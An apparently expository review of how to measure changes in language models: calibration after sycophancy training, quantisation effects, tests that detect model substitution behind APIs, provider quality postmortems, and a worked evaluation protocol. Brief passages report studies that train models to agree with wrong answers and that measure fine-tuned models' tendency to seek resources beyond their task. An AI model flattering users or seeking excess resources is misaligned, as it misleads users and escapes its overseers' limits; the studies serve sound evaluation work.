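Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding a model for agreeing with wrong answers harms its calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it. A control model had supervised tuning on correct trivia answers. The test used 1,000 MMLU questions from five subjects. Sahoo then fitted a correction on 200 of them and measured what error remained on the other 800:

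| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 0.060 |
| Neutral tuning | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 0.037 |
| Sycophancy training | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 0.042 |

The sycophancy-trained model's ECE did not differ significantly from that of the starting model (p = 0.38) or the control (p = 0.41). Despite its title, the study found no collapse in calibration. It is a weak test of whether sycophancy training harms calibration, because training was short and the starting model often corrected the planted answer (in two of three sampled prompts). Sahoo calls the starting model a base model, but the released Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained.

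The statistical test was weaker than it needed to be because it ignored that both models answered the same questions. It pooled the two models' results and split them at random. Randomly swapping the two models' results within each question would have kept the pairing. Sahoo estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.006. The published intervals imply that an unpaired comparison would need roughly 70,000. A paired comparison might need only about 7,000 if the two models' ECEs had a correlation of 0.9 across samples of questions.

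With 800 questions and 11 groups, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.04 by chance. The remaining ECE of 0.042, against 0.037 for the control, is therefore weak evidence for Sahoo's interpretation that tuning did damage the correction could not repair. The starting model also had more error left after correction than either tuned model. The correction had 20 adjustable numbers, which makes it much more likely to overfit than a single temperature. When Sahoo fitted it on only 50 questions, the control's ECE was 0.108, no better than before the correction.

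### What AUROC adds

Rescaling confidence doesn't change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. Multiple-choice questions are a small exception, because a temperature acts on all the options and can slightly reorder the top probabilities of different questions. If ECE rises after tuning and AUROC stays level, rescaling can probably reverse most of the increase. If AUROC falls, confidence has become less useful for finding errors, and rescaling won't fix that. The same paired bootstrap can test a change in AUROC, without the bias that affects ECE. With 700 right and 300 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.7, the standard error for one model is about 0.017.

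*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* compares AUROC with the M-ratio, a measure from psychology that adjusts for how well the model answers. The M-ratio is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$, where $d'$ measures how well the model answers, and meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that would produce the observed link between confidence and correctness in an ideal observer. A ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the model's performance would predict. The study tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in Q5_K_M, a format with about 5 bits per weight:

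| Subject | M-ratio, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The subjects rank in the same order in both formats by AUROC, but not by M-ratio. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.00 for the M-ratios, though the ranks in its table give −0.2. It concludes that quantisation changes how well the model monitors itself in different subjects relative to one another, and recommends using AUROC to compare formats.

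The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for restructuring is thin and comes from one model. Only arts changed its place relative to the others, from last to first. Several values of $d'$ were below 0.5, and dividing by such small, noisy numbers gives unstable ratios. The ranking can also change without any change of format. According to the paper's introduction, science was lowest, at 0.788, in an earlier 5-bit test of the same model on other questions, but here it is highest. The model sampled its answers with some randomness, and the study did not rerun the same questions in the same format to measure how much the results vary between runs. The AUROC ranking is uncertain too, because three of the 16-bit values lie within 0.012 of each other and each has a standard error of about 0.02.

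### When the verdict depends on the signal

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chat models trained with RLHF were often better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when the researchers estimated it from their answer probabilities. Most of these models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers used agreement among ten sampled answers instead. The ECE values were:

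| Model | TriviaQA: samples | TriviaQA: stated | SciQ: samples | SciQ: stated | TruthfulQA: samples | TruthfulQA: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
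| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking the model for four guesses, each with a probability, often helped further. It lowered ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 0.065.

A lower ECE did not always mean more informative confidence. On TriviaQA, stating confidence halved Llama 2's ECE. But after Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature to each signal, Llama 2's Brier score was worse with stated confidence (0.186) than with sampled answers (0.156). ChatGPT's rescaled scores were almost equal, at 0.138 with stated confidence and 0.142 with sampled answers, which suggests that the advantage of its stated confidence was mainly a better scale.

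Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. For all six of their instruct models, stated percentages had a much higher ECE on MMLU than token probabilities, averaging 0.61 against 0.22. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Tian and colleagues asked open questions and had each model rate its own best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a separate rating of every option, so the ratings didn't have to add up to 100% as token probabilities do. The studies also used different models, and Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples rather than with the probability of an answer letter.

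A finding that tuning harmed calibration applies only to the confidence signal and question format tested. If a product shows users the model's stated confidence as a percentage, a test of token probabilities could miss the change that matters to them. Comparing the baseline's token probabilities with the tuned model's stated confidence would be even worse, because the change of signal alone could produce the difference.

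## Detecting a change when only an API is available

People who use a model through an API, a service that receives a prompt over the internet and returns the model's output, can't see the weights. The provider may quantise the model, train it further or misconfigure it without telling them. Some resellers substitute a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its responses matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. Users can test whether an API's outputs have changed, but that alone doesn't show whether accuracy or calibration has fallen.

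### The null hypothesis

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a reference model answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the API. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are the same for every prompt in the test:

$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

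The reference can be a copy of the published weights on the user's own computer, or the same API at an earlier date.

This hypothesis covers everything that affects the output, including the serving software, the sampling settings and any instructions the provider adds to the prompt. An honest provider can therefore fail the test by choosing a different temperature. To avoid false alarms, *API-TAIL* (2026) sets its threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the advertised model instead of one. A provider that serves a mixture of models can weaken some tests, because many of the outputs still come from the advertised model.

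### Comparing sampled text

Gao and colleagues' test needs only the text that the API returns. In their main experiments, they asked for continuations of 25 short Wikipedia extracts and collected about ten completions per extract from each source, with up to 50 tokens each. For any two completions of the same extract, they counted the positions with the same token. The test statistic combines three averages of this count:

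$$D = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\,\bar k_{PQ}$$

Here $\bar k_{PP}$ is the average number of matching positions between two completions from the reference, $\bar k_{QQ}$ is the average for two from the API, and $\bar k_{PQ}$ is the average for one from each. Suppose completions from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and completions from different sources at 10. Then $D$ is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10, or 4. To test whether chance could explain this, the evaluator shuffles the completions between the two sources many times and recomputes $D$ each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $D$ is at least 4.

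In trials with quantised and watermarked models, the test detected the change a median of 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine providers. Eleven differed significantly from Meta's published weights, whether those weights were run at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

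### Ranking each response

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API response per prompt, but 100 from a local copy of the model. The test uses the local copy to score every response. At each position, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens actually used. A high score means that the response is unusual for this model.

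If the API's response scores higher than 73 of the 100 local ones, its relative rank $r$ is 0.73. When the API serves the same model, every value of $r$ between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, so the values for many prompts should be evenly spread. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from that:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

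Here $n$ is the number of prompts, and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are their relative ranks, sorted from lowest to highest. The real test uses 100 prompts, but with four, the evenly spread values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give an $\omega^2$ of 0.02. If the API's values are 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, its responses are mostly more unusual than the local ones, and $\omega^2$ rises to 0.41.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 4-bit and 8-bit versions of three models. They varied the share of responses from the quantised version between 0% and 100% and averaged the detection rate. The average was between 39% and 64% for the 4-bit versions, compared with 21% to 63% for Gao and colleagues' test. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it was 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, so the test could not detect them. The test also needs a local copy of the model, so it only works for models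 with published weights.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable next tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect much smaller changes. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of the rounding effects that also make answers flip between reruns, so the method compares averages:

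1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" ten times, requesting a single token of output and its log-probabilities each time.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. For every token that appears in any of the 20 responses, compute its average log-probability in each batch. If a response doesn't list a token, use the lowest log-probability in that response.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two batches over all $n$ tokens:

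$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|$$

5. Shuffle the 20 responses into two groups of ten many times and recompute $S$. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give at least the observed value.

Suppose the responses list only two tokens, whose average log-probabilities move from −0.50 to −0.56 and from −1.20 to −1.10. Then $S$ is (0.06 + 0.10)/2, or 0.08. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.003. A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning or quantisation usually changes weights throughout the model, which affects its output on almost any prompt.

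To compare this method with others, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each of five models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters). They fine-tuned the models on 1 to 512 examples, with or without LoRA, set some of the weights to zero, or added random noise. AUROC here is the chance that a comparison of the original with an altered version gives a larger test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself:

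| Method | AUROC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. The figures assume GPT-4.1's prices and one response to each prompt every hour, so a full test has to combine responses from several hours.

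Log-probability tracking also detected smaller changes than the other two methods. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning does. TinyChange contains no quantised models, so its results are only indirect evidence of how well these methods detect quantisation.

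Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected models with published weights. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An $S$ of 1 means token probabilities changed by a typical factor of 2.7, so the count leaves out many smaller changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

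### APIs that return no log-probabilities

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that leave the model's two most probable first tokens almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. With a near-tie, tiny rounding differences decide which token appears, so repeated requests return both. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

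One method sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those whose first token varies. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each token appears. Each later check needs only three responses per prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same token in all three responses, so relying on one prompt would cause many false alarms. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

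On an extended version of TinyChange, the method had an AUROC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. That covers a complete check of 15 requests every hour, whereas the $0.14 for log-probability tracking covers only one request. The best text-only alternative had an AUROC of 0.61 at the same cost.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

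### Why a detected change may be harmless

All these methods test whether the outputs have changed, but some changes don't affect quality. When Zhu and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' test to a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, the test detected a difference in every trial because each response was missing a space at the start. Restoring the space lowered the detection rate to 21%.

The size of the difference is also a poor guide to accuracy, as with KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between pairs of endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on coding problems differed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) says more generally that a shift in a deployed model's predictions can be detected without correct answers but doesn't establish that performance has got worse.

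The tests also don't show whether calibration has improved or worsened. To find out whether accuracy or calibration has worsened, a user needs questions with known answers and the model's responses to them from before the change. The user needs to have saved those responses already, because the provider may no longer offer the old version.

### Moonshot's checks on other hosts

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so many companies can host them. After users complained of uneven quality, it released a tool that compares these hosts with its own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests tool calls, in which the model requests an action such as a web search. It sends each host 4,000 requests and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on the official service. The measure is

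$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. With a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 85.2%, $F_1$ is 83.6%.

Moonshot tested its own service several times to measure normal variation. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the average $F_1$ between runs was 76%, so the company set the acceptable minimum at 73%. In November 2025, two hosts, NovitaAI (72.2%) and Chutes (68.1%), fell below it. NovitaAI's shortfall is small enough that a repeat test would be useful. The verifier also measures the share of tool calls that follow the required format, which ranged from 83% to 100%.

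A poor result can come from the serving software even when the weights are correct. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's test of an earlier Kimi K2 model in vLLM, which produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. The main cause was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. Without it, the model continued the user's text instead of replying. Fixes to the chat template raised the number of valid calls to 1,007. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents such calls.

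The newer version of the verifier measures accuracy as well as agreement with the official service, since an answer can match the official one and still be wrong. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks for hosts of Kimi K2.6. The first is whether the host enforces the correct sampling settings. Wrong settings had caused many of the poor scores that users reported. A later check uses AIME 2025 problems because their long answers can reveal quantisation damage and cache faults that don't show up in short answers. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. None of the checks measures calibration.

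### Degraded Claude quality in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced complaints about Claude's answers to three infrastructure bugs. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of these requests from 5 August, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

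Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups of users, but its evaluations did not show the problems users reported. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A fault that affects few requests is hard to find with a benchmark, even when it does serious harm. Suppose the first bug lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the requests it affected. If it affected 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points. If 10% of answers flipped, a paired test would need about 240,000 questions to detect that drop. If the bug affected 16% of requests, overall accuracy would fall by 3.2 points, and the test would need about 600 questions with the same share of flipped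 answers.

Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the other two changes, and added tests for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users and develop better tools for investigating user reports.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed another decline, in its coding tool and two related products, to three changes. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. In April, a new instruction told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Tests of the API would not have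 detected the problems, because all three changes were in the products built on it.

Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first through internal use or evaluations. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

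Anthropic reversed the reasoning and instruction changes and fixed the bug. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the coding tool's instructions. It also plans to give any change that might reduce quality a longer trial and then release it gradually. More of its staff will use the public version of the tool.

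## A measurement protocol from baseline to report

Suppose a company runs a service that answers multiple-choice exam questions and sends a question to a human tutor when the model's confidence is low. The company has an 8B base model, an instruction-tuned version of it, and an RLHF version made from the instruction-tuned one. It wants to serve the RLHF model with 4-bit weights to save memory, and needs to know what it would lose. All figures in this example are invented. The company should take the steps in order, because it has to make the early choices before seeing any results.

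### Fix the question and the smallest change that matters

The main question is whether quantising the RLHF model to 4-bit weights changes its accuracy or its overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy). A secondary question is which training stage caused the overconfidence.

The service gets 100,000 questions a month, so a one-point drop in accuracy means 1,000 more wrong answers a month. The company decides this is the smallest drop worth detecting and sets the limit for overconfidence at two points. If about 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, the sample-size formula for a two-sided test gives roughly 8,000 questions.

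The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test would find 80% of the time. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is 2.8 standard errors. With 8,000 questions the standard error is 0.35 points, so the minimum detectable change is 1.0 point. With 2,000 questions it would be 2.0 points, and the test could easily miss a loss above the company's limit.

### Freeze the baseline

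The baseline for the main question is the 16-bit RLHF model. The company saves the model's weights and records the serving program and its version, GPU type, batch size, prompt, decoding settings and maximum answer length. It runs the 4-bit version with the same settings and keeps all responses so it can rescore them later.

Published scores are a poor substitute for a fresh baseline run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because graders, datasets and policies change. OpenAI also revised the new model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

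### Choose the questions and the confidence signal

The questions should resemble those the service receives, and the baseline's accuracy on them should not be close to 0% or 100%. The company tests the probability of the chosen letter because the service uses it to decide when to call a tutor. Every version gets the same five example questions in its prompt, because base models often need examples to show good calibration.

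A service with open-ended answers could use agreement among sampled answers instead. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that this worked better than stated confidence for five commercial models on three question sets.

Measuring calibration also requires a large test set. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* measured ECE on 500 requests, and the best value among the reasonably accurate models was 0.066. With ten confidence groups, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.05 by chance on a set of that size. On 8,000 questions, it would show only about 0.01.

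### Rerun the baseline

Before testing the 4-bit model, the company runs the baseline a second time to get the noise floor. Suppose 160 of the 8,000 answers flip, with 78 losses and 82 gains. A clear excess of losses or gains between the two baseline runs would point to a fault in the test.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) compares a model with itself to check the measurement method. Kaplan sampled the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on each of 220 prompts, and another model rated every response from 1 to 7. The true average difference between two samples of one model is zero, even if the judge is biased. The measured difference was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. Kaplan then compared each modified model with the average of the two baseline ratings, which halves the baseline's contribution to the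 noise.

Reruns matter most on hard questions. When rerun with some randomness in its answers, the unmodified model got the same result as in its first run, right or wrong, on only 31 of 40 hard problems. A 4-bit version matched that first run on 35. Without the rerun, the 4-bit version's five changed results could have been mistaken for damage from quantisation.

Kaplan also tested speculative decoding, in which a faster model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them by a rule that preserves the full model's probabilities. Any difference in the results therefore points to the software, and this check exposed two faults during development. On Llama 3.1 8B, speculative decoding produced a small but significant drop of 0.14 points that Kaplan could not explain. The company could make a similar check by running the 16-bit weights in the server configuration it plans to use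 for the 4-bit model.

A test should also detect a loss that is known to exist. Kaplan included two versions of the model that skip some of its layers. Both had lost quality in earlier tests, and both again scored clearly lower. The company could use a 3-bit version for this check.

### Change one thing at a time, then cross the changes

The company runs all three versions at both precisions on the same 8,000 questions:

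| Version | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit | Overconfidence, 16-bit | Overconfidence, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62.0% | 60.5% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | 66.0% | 64.0% | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| RLHF | 68.0% | 65.0% | 16.0 | 18.5 |

If the company had compared only the 4-bit RLHF model with the 16-bit base model, it would have found accuracy 3.0 points higher and overconfidence 16.5 points higher. It might have concluded that 4-bit weights do no harm to accuracy but ruin calibration. Both conclusions would be wrong. Changing one thing at a time separates the effects:

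| Change | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | +4.0 | +5.0 |
| RLHF | +2.0 | +9.0 |
| 4-bit weights | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Total | +3.0 | +16.5 |

Training caused most of the overconfidence, and its gain in accuracy hid half of its own size in losses from quantisation.

This chain can't show whether tuning made the model more sensitive to quantisation. Testing that requires a crossed design, which measures every combination of the changes. Here, 4-bit weights lowered accuracy by 1.5 points in the base model and 3.0 points in the RLHF model. The difference between these effects, 1.5 points, is called an interaction. It is harder to detect than either effect because it combines the noise of both. If 10% of answers flip in each comparison and the flips are independent, the interaction's standard error is $\sqrt{0.20/8000}$, or 0.5 points, and the minimum detectable interaction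 is 1.4 points.

The prompt format can be a third factor. Suppose the chat template raises the RLHF model's overconfidence by another 2.5 points. If the company tested the base model with a plain prompt and the RLHF model with the template, it would wrongly attribute those 2.5 points to training. Testing every combination of three training stages, two precisions and two prompt formats takes 12 runs. The base model's results with the template should be interpreted cautiously, because they mostly measure how it handles an unfamiliar format.

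### Train more than once

The table describes only one RLHF checkpoint. Suppose three training runs with different random seeds reach 66.9%, 68.0% and 69.1%, gains of 4.9, 6.0 and 7.1 points over the base model. The middle checkpoint's gain has a 95% interval of about 4.9 to 7.1 points, which accounts only for the choice of questions. The training method's average gain, estimated from the three runs, has a 95% interval of 3.3 to 8.7 points. Adding more questions would barely narrow this second interval, because most of its width comes from differences between training runs.

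### An instrument that states its own resolution

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) combines these elements in an October study of fine-tuning. It measures dispositions, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or seeks more resources than its task needs. The design would also suit accuracy and calibration, which the study does not measure.

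Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers to 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The main baseline was the model trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning. This mattered because even training on correct answers lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

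In the null test, every model answered every question twice. The test included 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. Kaplan treated the 30 questions as the independent units, because answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree. On these questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero for 2 of 40 models and configurations, the number expected by chance.

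Each comparison came with a minimum detectable change. When Qwen reasoned before answering, this was about 3 points, because the model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time and so varied little. For Llama, it was 8 to 11 points.

The effect of the training data depended strongly on whether reasoning was on. After training on 75% harmful answers, Qwen's rate of desired answers was 1.2 points below the baseline with reasoning on and 30.4 points below it with reasoning off. Testing only with reasoning on would have missed almost all of the change.

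A second training run at 75% gave a drop of 2.3 points instead of 1.2, and one at 100% gave 12.4 instead of 12.1. Measurements of the models' internal activations were less stable, differing between two seeds by up to about 20% of the full effect. Resampling the test prompts changed the results by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would have been far too narrow.

The minimum detectable change of about 3 points doesn't include variation between servers. Readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to 3 points from one server to another, and some comparisons with reasoning enabled used different servers.

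### Rule out false changes

Contamination means a model has seen the test questions or their answers. If the tuning data contain them, accuracy and confidence can rise without a gain in ability. The company can check for this by searching the training data for its test questions and by testing on new ones. If tuning adds 6 points on a public benchmark but only 2 on new questions of similar difficulty, contamination may explain the other 4. Models that can search the web may also find answers during a test. In a change to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported rerunning 11 problems after removing leaked answers, and the model again answered 8 correctly. Some of the other three results might have changed in a rerun even if the leaked answers had still been available.

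Answer-extraction errors happen when the scoring program misreads a response. Suppose it can't read 1% of the baseline's answers and 4% of the modified model's, and 70% of the unread answers are right. Measured accuracy will fall by 2.1 points even if the modified model is as accurate as the baseline. The program can also fail to extract stated confidence, since some responses contain no readable percentage. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 small open models on five benchmarks with five prompt variants, and found that conclusions about reliability could change with the evaluation software. The company should count unreadable answers separately and check a sample of flipped answers by hand.

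A change in how often a model refuses can raise or lower its measured accuracy, depending on whether refused questions are counted. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, and after tuning it answers 950 and gets 660 right. Its accuracy over all questions rises from 60% to 66%, but its accuracy on the questions it answers falls from 75% to 69%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on a test of factual knowledge, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score for right answers minus wrong ones was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

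A response that runs out of tokens is another kind of non-answer. In Kaplan's October study, the unmodified Qwen almost never ran out, but the version trained on correct medical advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions. Kaplan asked those questions again, up to three times. Dropping the cut-off responses may have hidden part of the change, so an evaluator should report how many there were.

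### Test the changes and report them by domain

The 4-bit RLHF model had 520 losses and 280 gains, so its accuracy fell by 3.0 points (95% interval 2.3 to 3.7), clearly more than the company's one-point limit. Overconfidence rose by 2.5 points (interval about 1.8 to 3.2), so the rise is real but may be smaller than the two-point limit. Both results remain significant if the company halves the p-value threshold to 2.5% to account for running two main tests.

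The four subjects, with 2,000 questions each, look very different:

| Subject | Losses | Gains | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 220 | 60 | −8.0 | <0.001 |
| Law | 120 | 80 | −2.0 | 0.005 |
| Science | 100 | 75 | −1.3 | 0.06 |
| History | 80 | 65 | −0.8 | 0.21 |

Holm's method corrects for running four tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The p-values for mathematics and law are below their thresholds, but the one for science is not, because 0.06 is above 0.05/2. Mathematics accounts for two thirds of the overall drop, so the company could keep the 16-bit model for that subject alone.

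Real results vary as much. Kaplan's September study found that 3-bit weights lowered Qwen's average rating by 0.70 points, but the drop was 0.09 for arithmetic, 0.46 for English prose and 1.11 for hard problems. The small drop for arithmetic partly reflects a ceiling, since every baseline answer already had the top rating. With 4-bit weights, Qwen's overall rating was equivalent to the original's, within a margin of 0.3 points fixed in advance. Kaplan extends this conclusion to every domain, but with 40 prompts per domain, the intervals for Chinese and for hard problems were too wide to support it.

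Calibration varies by domain too. Xie and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.069 for Qwen3 4B on GSM8K and 0.255 on TriviaQA. However, the model's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.773 on GSM8K.

### What model reports include

Developers rarely report calibration alongside accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine reports, which cover closed models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and open ones such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2. They call their review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include calibration results.

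Two system cards from September 2026 suggest that the reporting of calibration has changed little. Anthropic scores factual answers as right minus wrong, with zero for declining, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. This penalises bad guesses but doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, and the card has no section on calibration. The hallucination section of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports how often the model makes errors in conversations that users had flagged, but gives no calibration figures.

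*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and computed Brier scores. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than random guessing with confidence set to the true chance of being right. Outside tests like this can compare released models, but without the earlier checkpoints they can't show which training stage affected calibration.

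Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, and want reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. A report on a modified model needs a little more. The company's could fit in one table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison | RLHF model with 4-bit weights against the same model at 16 bits |
| Setup | Weights, quantisation method and sample text, server, prompt, decoding |
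| Questions | 8,000 in four subjects, checked for contamination |
| Noise floor | 2.0% of answers flipped in a baseline rerun |
| Accuracy | 68.0% to 65.0%; 520 losses, 280 gains; 95% interval for the drop 2.3 to 3.7 |
| Minimum detectable change | 1.0 point of accuracy |
| Confidence signal | Probability of the chosen letter |
| Mean confidence | 84.0% to 83.5% |
| ECE | 0.160 to 0.185; about 0.01 expected by chance |
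| Brier score and AUROC | 0.23 to 0.25; 0.70 to 0.69 |
| Refused, cut off or unreadable | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| Repeats | Number of training seeds and quantised files |

### What the protocol costs

The full design may be too expensive for most teams. With three training runs for each of the two tuned stages, it has seven models, including the base model. Testing each one at two precisions and with two prompt formats takes 28 evaluation runs and produces 224,000 answers. The repeats also add four training runs.

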